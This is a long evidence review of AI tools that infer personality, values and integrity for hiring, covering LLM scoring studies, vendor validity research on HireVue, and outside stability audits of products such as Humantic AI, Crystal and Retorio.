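Much simpler software can also detect part of what raters respond to. In a University of Cape Town master's thesis, *Examining personality assessment in asynchronous video interviews (AVI)*, Cronje (2025) counted keywords in the answers of 161 mock candidates. The resulting HEXACO scores had an overall correlation of .29 with those of 15 trained raters, though agreement varied by trait.

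*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that InterviewBERT, developed by Dai and colleagues at Sapia.ai, drew on more than 3 million interview transcripts. Its scores had an average correlation of .37 with applicants' own questionnaire scores for the HEXACO traits, and .45 for openness. InterviewBERT therefore did far better than the self-report models in the Hickman study.

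The amount of data may explain this, since Hickman and colleagues suggested that self-report models might improve with larger samples. A less welcome possibility is that applicants who want the job try to look good in both the interview and the questionnaire, and the software partly detects this effort.

### Prompting a large language model

In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the transcripts of 685 mock interviews for a fictional management traineeship. They prompted each LLM to act as a psychologist, score extraversion and conscientiousness from 1 to 5, and explain its scores. For comparison, they trained a smaller model on the same interviews. Many of the same researchers wrote *Beyond traditional interviews*, which probably used many of the same recordings.

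They measured agreement with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted score − actual score)² / Σ(average score − actual score)²

Giving everyone the average score would produce an R² of 0, and a negative R² is worse than that.

| Target | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Smaller trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, observers | .40 | .53 | .36 |
| Conscientiousness, observers | .08 | .11 | .23 |
| Extraversion, self-report | .10 | .18 | .09 |
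| Conscientiousness, self-report | below 0 | below 0 | .03 |

GPT-4 did well on extraversion, even though it had no training on these interviews. Its R² of .53 implies a correlation of at least .73 with the observers' ratings. On conscientiousness it did worse than the smaller model, and giving everyone the average score would have come closer to people's own answers than GPT-4's scores did.

The prompt made a big difference. The one behind the table told the LLM which trait each question was about. Without this hint, GPT-4's R² with observers for conscientiousness fell from .11 to about zero. When the researchers specified which aspect of the trait each question targeted, such as organisation or diligence, and averaged GPT-4's scores for those aspects, R² rose to .41. A recruiter who pastes a transcript into a chatbot is unlikely to supply these details.

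The LLMs also gave different scores to the same words. When the researchers submitted every transcript twice, GPT-4's two sets of scores correlated .79 for extraversion and .61 for conscientiousness. When 145 participants repeated the interview, typically seven months later, the correlations were .59 and .39. Zhang and colleagues give .80 as the recommended level for hiring. The smaller model always gives the same transcript the same score, but it did no better on the repeated interviews.

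The team also asked the LLMs to rate overall interview performance, and compared the results with professional recruiters' ratings. R² was negative, which can happen even when the ranking is good, because R² falls if an LLM scores everyone too high. The researchers therefore compared shortlists as well. For jobs with fewer than ten places, less than 10% of the LLMs' choices matched the recruiters'. The match passed 50% only when there were more than 200 places, and choosing 200 of the 685 people at random would give a match of about 29%.

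*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three LLMs newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. It used real research interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and compared the LLMs' scores with a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The highest correlation was .25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. Asking the LLMs to reason step by step did not make them more accurate. Although the scores were inaccurate, they were very similar across repeated runs.

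*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) appears to use the same 518 interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. It also tests fine-tuning, which continues a language model's training on examples of the task. Every correlation stayed below .26. Bad prompts therefore don't fully explain the low correlations, although 518 interviews is a small number to learn from.

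These results are weaker evidence against the systems than they seem. A ten-item questionnaire has only two questions per trait, so its scores contain a lot of random error. If their reliability were .60, an observed correlation of .25 would be about .32 without that error. Human observers may not do much better. In the three Hickman samples, raters' scores correlated with people's own scores at an average of .33 for extraversion and .09 for conscientiousness.

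Matšenas and colleagues got higher correlations by having an LLM hold the conversation. In their experiment, 33 people had 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire. The correlations between chat and questionnaire scores ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. With so few people, these figures are very imprecise. The correlation for conscientiousness was .42, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .09 to .67. Doing the chats first may also have influenced how people answered the questionnaire.

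The chat questions were close to questionnaire items. One asked whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, which is almost a direct question about extraversion. This may be a sensible way to design an interview, but it gives up the technology's supposed advantage of observing how people behave instead of asking them what they are like.

A method from October 2026 gives LLMs examples to compare each person with. Human ratings are expensive, and ratings from one set of interview questions don't fit another set directly. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, get round this in several steps:

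1. Software turns each recording into text, including descriptions of the voice and face.
2. An LLM rewrites the interviews that already have human ratings to fit the format of the new interview.
3. For each new person, the software finds the 50 most similar rated interviews and picks five whose personality ratings differ widely.
4. Three LLMs read the five examples with their ratings, score the new person, and the software averages their scores.

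The researchers used an LLM to score two collections of interviews, giving it human ratings from one collection as examples when it scored the other. The examples cut the average squared error by 43.8% for the 644 people in one collection, from .405 to .228, and by 17.0% for the 677 people in the other, from .199 to .165. The larger improvement lowered a typical error from about 0.64 points to 0.48 on the five-point scale. Among the 644 people, the error for honesty-humility more than halved. For extraversion, however, a different LLM with no examples did slightly better than the full method.

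A smaller error doesn't always mean a better ranking of applicants. If an LLM scores everyone half a point too high, correcting this reduces the error but leaves the order unchanged. One of the team's checks suggests that much of the larger improvement, from .405 to .228, was of this kind. Averaging the human ratings of the five examples, without using the LLMs, gave an error of .291, which is about two thirds of the way to .228. For the 677 people, the same method nearly doubled the error, so the LLMs' reading of the interview clearly mattered there. The three LLMs agreed only weakly with each other on some traits.

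### Values and decisions

Values are probably harder to infer than traits, because people who hold the same values can rank them differently. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used model treats values such as security, achievement and benevolence as competing priorities. An employer may know that an applicant cares about both loyalty and honesty without knowing which the applicant would put first if a colleague broke a safety rule.

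*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether an interview reveals choices of this kind. An LLM interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, covering ten psychological topics and asking follow-up questions. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas that had no correct answer, including some adapted from conflicts between Schwartz's values. GPT-5 tried to predict each person's choices.

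| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| A summary of the interview | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview made no detectable difference. The sample was small, but the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had another LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas, it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. It also searched the transcripts for material relevant to each dilemma, without access to anyone's answers. It found some in 52% of cases, but the option this material favoured matched the person's choice in only 35% of those cases, while guessing the most common answer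 would have been right in 48%. People had described what they cared about in general terms, which rarely showed what they would choose in a particular dilemma.

The interviews did contain some information about personality. GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular scheme. Adding the follow-up questions raised its success rate from 33% to 54%. Its success rate at guessing whether people were high or low on each Big Five trait rose only from 60% to 62%.

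Su and colleagues cite more encouraging work from 2024 by Joon Sung Park and others, in which LLMs used two-hour interviews to reproduce people's survey answers fairly well. General attitudes may be easier to predict than choices between conflicting obligations. People may also answer some of the dilemmas differently from one week to the next, in which case no interview could predict their choices well.

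Software that can reproduce someone's answers to a values questionnaire might still fail to predict their decisions, which is a stricter test. An employer that pays for a "values alignment" score presumably wants to know how the applicant will act, so the vendor would need evidence that the profile predicts actions, in addition to evidence that it matches a questionnaire.

### Impression or character

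A model trained on observer ratings learns to predict the impression a person makes. Any cue that affects the raters will help the model predict their ratings, whether or not it is related to the trait. A high score for conscientiousness could mean that the person is conscientious, or that they talk in a way that makes strangers think so.

The Hickman models gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who talked more, used longer words and said things like "yes" and "OK" less often. The researchers thought these cues made sense for the trait. The cues could also be signs of education or verbal skill, and the students' academic records give some support for this.

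| Correlation with | Students' own conscientiousness scores | Software's conscientiousness scores |
|---|---|---|
| High-school grades | .22 and .25 | .09 to .21 |
| Verbal score on the SAT, a US university entrance test | −.01 and .06 | .10 to .19 |

All of these correlations are small, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the software was partly scoring how articulate the students were.

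Looks can influence raters too. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, observers' extraversion ratings correlated .25 with attractiveness ratings based on a few seconds of video, while people's own extraversion scores correlated only .12 with them.

Training on observers' ratings is only one reason that software agrees with observers. GPT-4 had learned from neither the observers' ratings nor the participants' self-ratings, yet it agreed much better with the observers. This is probably because GPT-4 and the observers judged the same interview, whereas people filling in a questionnaire can draw on everything they remember about themselves.

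There is a serious case for using observer ratings anyway. Hickman and colleagues draw on a theory by Robert Hogan, the founder of Hogan Assessments, that divides personality into identity, which is how people see themselves, and reputation, which is how others see them. They also cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones as evidence that self-ratings and observer ratings both help to predict behaviour. In some jobs the impression is part of the work. A receptionist who seems warm to strangers is doing the job well, whatever a questionnaire might show. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports an average correlation of .24 between automated interview scores and outcomes in five organisations, though those scores measured competencies rather than traits.

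This defence is strongest when the observers know the person. A colleague who has watched someone meet deadlines for a year has seen conscientious behaviour, while a research assistant who has watched a seven-minute video has mostly seen how the person talks. Agreement among more research assistants doesn't solve the problem because, as Hickman and colleagues acknowledge, it may partly reflect shared stereotypes about appearance.

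The difference between impression and character matters most for honesty. Shan and colleagues' largest proportional improvement was for honesty-humility, but their method predicted how sincere and modest the human raters thought each person was. An applicant who lies convincingly will seem honest to the raters, and software that accurately reproduces their judgements will give that applicant a high score. Researchers could detect this mistake only with evidence from outside the interview, such as ratings by former colleagues or records of the applicant's behaviour at work.

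## Studies of whether the scores predict work outcomes

Few studies of AI scoring have checked whether people with higher scores later perform better, stay longer or misbehave less. The best of them comes from a vendor, and it tested competencies rather than character.

### HireVue's five organisations

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* combines results from five American organisations. Four of its five authors worked at HireVue, and the fifth, Christopher Hartwell, was at Utah State University. They built models for 15 competencies. Unlike the laboratory researchers, they trained their models on real applicants' interviews, which 30 trained raters had scored.

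Four of the studies were predictive and used applicants, and one was concurrent and used existing staff. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published correlations and sample sizes.

| Job | What the score covered | Outcome | People | r | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales, by phone | Drive for results and initiative | Revenue compared with marketing cost | 228 | .27 | .14 to .39 |
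| Retail call centre | Adaptability, communication, composure, dependability, service orientation | Mix of supervisors' evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | .23 | .08 to .37 |
| Insurance call centre (existing staff) | Dependability, composure, problem solving, communication, team orientation | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | .26 | .14 to .37 |
| Factory maintenance | Safety and compliance | Supervisor's rating after three months | 292 | .20 | .09 to .31 |
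| Insurance call centre | Composure, problem solving | Supervisor's rating after three months | 180 | .23 | .09 to .36 |

The average correlation, weighted by sample size, is .24, which means about 58 good hires in a hundred rather than 50. The researchers did not correct it for range restriction or for unreliable outcome measures, so the true relationship among all applicants is probably somewhat stronger. The uncorrected average for structured interviews that people score is .32, from 105 results. HireVue's software therefore seems to predict a little less well than human interviewers, but the researchers estimate that it would save an employer screening 25,000 applicants a year about 12,500 hours of rating.

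That comparison is between different jobs and employers. Nobody independently rated the interviews in these five organisations, so the study can't show whether people watching the same recordings would have predicted performance better than the software did.

The results are more convincing because they are consistent and the outcomes include sales and customers' opinions as well as supervisors' ratings. But the researchers did not register their plans in advance, and if HireVue chose these five studies from a larger number, the average could be too high. The same concern applies to publishers' studies of integrity tests.

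The researchers also compared different groups' scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The gaps ranged from −.20 to .10. Women scored slightly lower than men, by .09 to .14, in all three call centres with data on sex. Black applicants scored .20 lower than white applicants for the maintenance job but .09 higher at one of the call centres. In their manuscript, the researchers describe 12 of the 14 gaps as statistically compatible with zero, but their confidence intervals support this for only nine.

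These differences are small partly because HireVue's training penalised gaps between groups, along with errors and large weights. Two psychologists decided how much accuracy to give up for smaller gaps. Even a small gap can matter when an employer is very selective. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a gap of .20 means that a cut-off passing 50% of white applicants would pass 42% of Black applicants, and one passing 10% of white applicants would pass about 7% of Black applicants.

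### Competencies and character

HireVue's researchers define competencies as clusters of knowledge, skills, abilities and other attributes that contribute to success at work. They suggest that conscientious people will tend to do well on dependability, drive for results and safety, but they treat problem solving as distinct from personality.

In three of the five organisations, the software combined several competencies into one score, so nobody can tell which of them predicted performance. The insurance sales and maintenance studies each used a single competency that is fairly close to character. Their correlations of .27 and .20 are the study's closest evidence for character screening, but the outcomes were revenue and a supervisor's overall opinion. The maintenance study did not test whether people with high safety scores had fewer accidents or broke fewer rules.

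The scores also overlap heavily. Across 34 organisations, applicants' communication scores correlated on average at .74 with their scores for other competencies, and at .83 with composure. They correlated less strongly, at .66, with human ratings of communication. Every score may therefore depend largely on how clearly the person speaks. That would be useful in a call centre, where speaking clearly is much of the job, and it could explain most of the .24 even if the software detected nothing about character. It is a less natural explanation for the maintenance workers' results, although supervisors may also think better of people who express themselves well.

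Scores that agree closely with human raters don't always predict performance this well. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* tested software that scores skills from spoken responses to simulated work. The software's agreement with human scorers, at .66 to .74, was as good as HireVue's, but its scores had uncorrected correlations of only .08 to .21 with supervisors' ratings of existing staff. Adding these scores to the assessments already in use explained another 2.8% of the variation in performance.

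### Personality scores in real interviews

Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, tested personality scores more directly. They trained models on interviewers' personality ratings from interviews in which nothing was at stake, then applied the models to people competing for a job. A vendor that develops its software on paid volunteers also relies on a model trained in low-stakes conditions working on real applicants.

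The first of the two studies covered 107 people. The software's scores again matched interviewers' impressions better than they matched what applicants or their referees reported. Scores from all four sources distinguished poorly between traits. The software's scores for every trait except emotional stability were also strongly related to how many words the applicant had spoken.

The second study compared the scores of only 25 people with supervisors' later ratings of their job performance. Stevenor and colleagues found weak to moderate relationships, none statistically significant. An employer can conclude very little from this either way, because with 25 people a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and hardly any hiring method does that well before statistical correction.

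The number of people a study needs depends on how strong the true correlation is. For an 80% chance of a significant result, it is roughly

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

| True correlation | Chance that a study of 25 people detects it | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 8% | 780 |
| .24 | 21% | 135 |
| .40 | about half | 45 |
| .50 | about three quarters | 30 |

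If these personality scores were as useful as HireVue's competency scores, a study of 25 people would fail to detect a relationship with work outcomes about four times in five, and it would probably also find none if the scores were useless. An observed correlation of .24 among 25 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from −.17 to .58.

### Photographs and careers

Guenzel and colleagues used the LinkedIn photographs of 70,593 men and 26,316 women who had graduated from American MBA programmes since 2000. They scored each face on the Big Five personality traits with an algorithm that other researchers had trained on photographs and questionnaire answers from 128,453 people. In an earlier test of the algorithm, the correlations between photo scores and people's own questionnaire scores ranged from .14 to .36.

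Guenzel and colleagues then calculated which combination of photo traits went with each outcome. They compared the 20% of graduates whose combination was most favourable with the 20% whose combination was least favourable.

| Difference between the top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in first job after the MBA | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| The same, allowing for school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.3% | 4.7% |
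| Pay growth over the next five years | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Time spent at first employer | 20% | 37% |

The facial traits that predicted a good result differed by outcome. People with more extraverted-looking faces tended to have higher starting pay, but they also tended to have attended lower-ranked business schools and to stay in jobs for less time. Women with more conscientious-looking faces tended to have higher starting pay but slower pay growth afterwards. An employer would have to choose which outcome it wanted before it could decide which faces to prefer. The photo scores also explained only a small part of the variation in careers.

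Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, estimates pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. It doesn't see what anyone is actually paid. Two classmates with the same title at the same company would get much the same estimate even if one was far better at the job. The study therefore measures which jobs people get, and that depends on the people who hire and promote them.

The people who make decisions about hiring and pay can usually see the applicant's face. Suppose that two graduates have identical personalities, but one looks more confident and interviewers favour people who look confident. The confident-looking graduate will get better-paid jobs, and a photo score that picks up the same look will correctly predict the higher pay. That prediction would reflect how employers respond to a face rather than any difference in personality. If employers then used the score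 to choose whom to interview, they would be repeating their past preferences under the label of personality.

Guenzel and colleagues allow for something like this. They list three possible links between faces and personality: genes that affect both, exposure to hormones, and people's reactions to a face, which may shape how its owner behaves. They leave open which of these explains their results. Controlling for attractiveness removes part of the problem, but a face can look competent or trustworthy without being attractive. The photo scores correlate with questionnaire scores at .14 to .36, and squaring those figures gives the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that they account for, only about 2% to 13%. The photo scores therefore contain plenty besides self-reported personality that could be related to pay.

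Some evidence points the other way. Among men, conscientiousness and extraversion had the strongest positive relationships with starting pay, which roughly matches older research linking questionnaires to job performance. But the relationship for conscientiousness disappeared when the researchers compared men from the same school. A better test would be to give the same graduates a questionnaire and check whether the photo score still predicted pay among people with equal questionnaire scores.

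Guenzel and colleagues say that their work is not an argument for using photo scores in hiring. They call the practice statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because people can't easily change their faces. An employer could adjust the scores so that every racial group passed at the same rate, but it would still reject individuals within each group for how they look. The researchers add that people would have less reason to work on their faults if the improvement didn't show in their faces. In March 2025 their abstract described the method as suitable for wide adoption in hiring, while also noting ethical concerns. By February 2026 they had removed that description, and they now present the method as a tool for academic research.

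### AI interviews that people scored

The largest experiment on AI interviewing, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), compared AI and human interviewers but did not test AI scoring. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. In every case, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's results on a test of language and reasoning, then decided whether to offer the person a job.

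Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to an AI interviewer, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be employed a month later. Most of the increase in retention came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month.

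The extra hires do not seem to have been worse workers, since Jabarian and Henkel report no decline in the productivity of the people hired in the 2026 version of their paper. They attribute this to the AI running more consistent interviews and collecting more of the information recruiters need. The AI covered the required topics in 42% of interviews, compared with 39% for human recruiters. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the technology is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

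Two features of the experiment make the result harder to apply elsewhere. PSG had a steady supply of vacancies and made an offer to anyone who was good enough, so more offers meant more hires. An employer with ten vacancies would still hire ten people. And recruiters in the human group were judging interviews they had conducted themselves, whereas in the AI group they were judging recordings of someone else's. Some of the effect could come from that change. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.)

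The recruiters rated applicants' experience, English, salary expectations and risk of leaving soon, and only the last has much to do with character. The voice agent did not rate anyone's personality, integrity or values. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) distinguishes the quality of a dialogue from the validity of a selection method. The experiment provides evidence about who should ask the questions, so it does not support a vendor's personality scores. To test the scores, researchers would have to keep the interviews the same and randomly vary whether a person or the software judged the applicants.

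### Misconduct

None of these researchers tested whether an AI score for integrity or values predicts theft, unexcused absence or rule-breaking after hiring. HireVue's study came closest at the retail call centre, where a combined quality score included adherence to standards. In the Philippine experiment, the rate of involuntary dismissals did not differ significantly between the groups, according to Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*. But employers dismiss people for poor work as well as misconduct, and the experiment had no AI score to compare with the dismissals.

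Some research uses AI to look for dishonesty during the interview. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) trained models on the facial expressions and head movements of people in 121 recorded interviews to estimate how much they had used four kinds of impression management (tactics for making themselves look good). For 30 other people, the estimates correlated at .53 to .72 with their own reports of the tactics they used. Human interviewers' judgements did far worse, at −.26 to .15.

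These are high correlations, but with only 30 people, the true value behind even the .53 could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .75. The models also learned from people's own admissions, a weakness found in many studies of integrity tests. The study did not follow anyone into a job, so it does not show whether people who exaggerate their achievements to get hired go on to steal.

In a useful study, an employer would score applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and later collect records of misconduct from someone other than the workers. The study would need to be large because the correlation may be small. For older integrity tests, the corrected correlation with recorded misconduct was only .15 in the more cautious of the two big meta-analyses. If an AI score had an observed correlation of .10 with recorded misconduct, researchers would need to follow about 780 hires to have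 a good chance of detecting it. The large employers that buy these tools easily hire that many people and already keep disciplinary records.

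## Outside audits of products on the market

Outsiders can rarely check whether a vendor's scores predict how well people do the job, because that takes the employer's records. But they can submit the same application twice with one thing changed, such as the file format of a CV or the background of a video. These changes have nothing to do with the applicant's character or the job, so if the score changes, it partly reflects the file format or the background. Unreliability limits how well a score can predict anything, so a score that changes a lot in these tests can't be a good measure of character.

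Researchers call this a stability audit and can run it without seeing the vendor's code. Passing is weak evidence that a product measures values or character, because software that scored applicants by the length of their surnames would also pass.

### CVs and LinkedIn profiles: Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from the text of a CV or LinkedIn profile. Both score dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the four traits of a commercial scheme called DiSC, and Humantic AI also scores the Big Five. Employers can use either product to rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal profile, although the DiSC website describes DiSC scores as "not recommended for pre-employment screening".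 Both companies advertised accuracy of 80% or more without explaining how they had measured it.

The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 and ran their tests between November 2020 and September 2021. They recruited 94 people aged 21 to 40, of whom 89 supplied a CV, 92 a LinkedIn address and 32 a Twitter name. They made several versions of each CV, scored them, and compared the results in pairs.

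Their main measure was the rank correlation, which shows whether two scorings put people in the same order. When no two people tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the gap between a person's two ranks and n is the number of people. Rhea and colleagues required at least .90, which a standard textbook calls the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals. (The .80 that Zhang and colleagues used is the same textbook's standard for comparing groups.) Even .90 is fairly forgiving. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in seven of the people in the top half on the first scoring would fall into the bottom half on the second.

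The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits.

| What differed between the two scorings | Humantic AI | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| File format (PDF and Word for Humantic AI, PDF and plain text for Crystal) | .982 to .998 | .822 to .918 |
| A LinkedIn address added to the CV | .077 to .688 | not tested |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | .177 to .712 | .233 to .526 |
| Nothing, scored twice in a row | above .95 | identical |
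| Nothing, scored 31 days apart | .962 to .998 | identical |
| The person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | .225 to .768 | .531 to .868 |

The file-format result for Crystal is the clearest failure, because the words on the CV were the same in both formats. The PDF scores were about four months older than the plain-text ones, so a software update could have contributed, but this is less likely because Crystal's plain-text scores didn't change over a month. The problem arose partly because its scores for steadiness and conscientiousness fell into separate clusters, so a tiny difference in how the software read a file could move someone across the gap from one cluster to another.

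An employer would have had trouble noticing that people's rankings changed between runs, because Crystal's median score for dominance was 5 every time and the other medians barely moved.

Both products let employers rank applicants scored from CVs against others scored from LinkedIn profiles, which only makes sense if the source doesn't matter. For dominance in Crystal, the correlation between the two sources was .233. At that level, about 42% of the people in the top half on one source would be in the bottom half on the other, compared with 50% if they were picked at random. The vendors have a better defence on this comparison, because people write CVs and LinkedIn profiles differently, and a 26-year-old's profile can change a good deal in eight months. That could explain why the scores differ, but it doesn't justify ranking the two kinds of score together.

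The researchers also tested whether one version generally produced higher scores than the other. They made 99 such comparisons for Humantic AI. About five of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers set stricter thresholds. Several differences passed even the strictest threshold. Adding a LinkedIn address to a CV raised the median extraversion score from 4.14 to 6.38 out of 10.

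Researchers auditing Humantic AI noticed early on that a CV containing a LinkedIn address often got exactly the same personality profile as the LinkedIn page. They suspected that the software was ignoring the CV. To check, they submitted documents containing a LinkedIn address and an email address, followed by a PDF that was blank except for the email address. This PDF received the same personality scores, along with a name, photograph and job history that appeared only on LinkedIn.

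Humantic AI had permanently linked the two addresses, and it used the link whenever that email address appeared again, whatever the new CV contained. One participant had listed contact details for referees, and the software linked a referee's email address to the participant's LinkedIn page. If that referee later applied for a job through the same software, the employer could receive someone else's personality scores. A new CV could also change the scores for the linked LinkedIn profile, as happened when the researchers submitted one containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Humantic AI's opt-out form seemed to have no effect.

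Rhea and colleagues call the links "often" incorrect in their abstract and "sometimes" incorrect in their introduction, but give no error rate. They ran the linking experiments on their own accounts, which was the ethical choice but leaves the frequency of errors unknown.

LinkedIn links on CVs also made Humantic AI look more consistent than it was. Of the 84 people with usable scores from both their CV and their LinkedIn profile, 57 had a link on the CV, so the software was probably reading LinkedIn both times. Among the other 27, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from −.310 to .297. With so few people, all of these are compatible with no relationship.

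Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, and they couldn't rule out that the company changed its software after finding out. They report no response from Crystal. Their participants were mostly young, and they tested the trait scores but not the "match" scores that employers use for ranking. The figures describe software from 2020 and 2021, which both companies may have changed since. The team's companion paper, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), sets out the method so that others can repeat it on newer products.

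### Bookshelves, glasses and answers in German

Journalists have run similar tests on interview software. In 2021 reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested a Munich start-up's product that derived a Big Five personality profile from video. According to the broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), they made several hundred clips. In some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. For others, video producers edited recordings of a varied group of people so that only one thing changed at a time.

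Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes how producers tested Retorio's software by altering videos. The software rated an actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated an Asian man as much more conscientious when a bookshelf or a picture was added behind him. Darkening a video of a Black woman lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changing the sound made little difference, although Retorio said that it analysed voice as well as appearance.

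The edited clips are the stronger evidence. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so some of the score differences between her outfits could come from her delivery, but adding a bookshelf to an existing recording doesn't change how the person speaks. The test involved few people, so it shows that backgrounds can change scores but not how much they would change a typical applicant's.

Retorio replied that these factors count "just like in a normal job interview". This is probably accurate, since Retorio says its model draws on observer ratings by peers, and a bookshelf may well sway human raters too. But with this reply Retorio gives up the claim vendors make for these tools, that they are more objective than interviewers. Christoph Hohenberger, a Retorio founder, also said the company intended the software to assist recruiters, not to filter applicants automatically.

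Retorio now presents its product mainly as a training platform for staff, though it still describes clients using it to screen video applications. People can easily reproduce the effect of lighting and glasses on their own Big Five scores with the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, which is a public demonstration and not a hiring product.

Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who also worked on the Humantic AI and Crystal audit, ran a cruder test of two products, MyInterview and Curious Thing. She advertised a made-up office job through both and applied for it herself. Instead of answering the questions, she read aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement (*We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, MIT Technology Review, 2021).

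Curious Thing, which interviews applicants by phone, had scored her English at 8.5 out of 9 after a normal interview. When she answered in German, it scored her English at 6 out of 9, and it gave the same score when she repeated the test. MyInterview produced a personality assessment and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. Its speech-to-text system had transcribed her German as nonsensical English, including "Sociology, does it iron?"

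Han Xu, a founder of Curious Thing, said nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "extremely valuable" for the company's research. Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the software had inferred the personality traits from the speaker's voice, not from the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, responded that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality.

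The test shows that both systems scored an interview they should have rejected. It doesn't show how accurate either product was for ordinary interviews, because it used a single applicant reading an encyclopaedia in the wrong language. The Curious Thing result also concerns language ability, not character. Donnelly's explanation raises a larger problem for MyInterview. If the product can generate a full personality profile from voice alone, an employer can't tell from the profile whether the applicant's answers contributed anything. Both results describe the products as they were in 2021.

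### HireVue drops facial analysis

HireVue stopped scoring applicants' faces, though no outside test had led it to do so. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, partly over its use of facial analysis. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments and would phase it out of existing ones.

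HireVue said its own research had found that facial analysis no longer added significantly to the predictions because the company's language analysis had improved so much. Kevin Parker, its chief executive at the time, acknowledged that public concern had also played a part.

On this account, facial analysis may once have added something useful, but outsiders can't check how much because the evidence is the company's own. HireVue has withdrawn the feature, so older criticisms of it for judging facial expressions don't apply to its current scoring of transcripts.

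### Pymetrics and the limits of a cooperative audit

An audit with the company's cooperation can go much deeper, but the company helps decide what the auditors examine. Pymetrics sold games that compared applicants with an employer's successful staff. It gave computer scientists at Northeastern University access to its source code and paid the university for the work. Four of the auditors and four people from Pymetrics described the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021).

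The auditors mainly checked whether Pymetrics did what it said about bias. The company had promised to test each model before use, and to reject any model under which the pass rate for one sex or ethnic group was less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The auditors checked that the code ran this test correctly and looked for ways staff could bypass it, by mistake or on purpose. They concluded that Pymetrics had kept its promise, which outsiders could not have established without the code.

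The auditors did not examine whether the games measured lasting traits, whether someone who played twice would get similar results, or whether high scorers did better work. The four-fifths test covered only sex and ethnicity, not disability or age. These are large omissions for anyone deciding whether to buy the games. Passing the test does not show that the games pick better workers, because a lottery with enough applicants would also pass by selecting people from every group at about the same rate.

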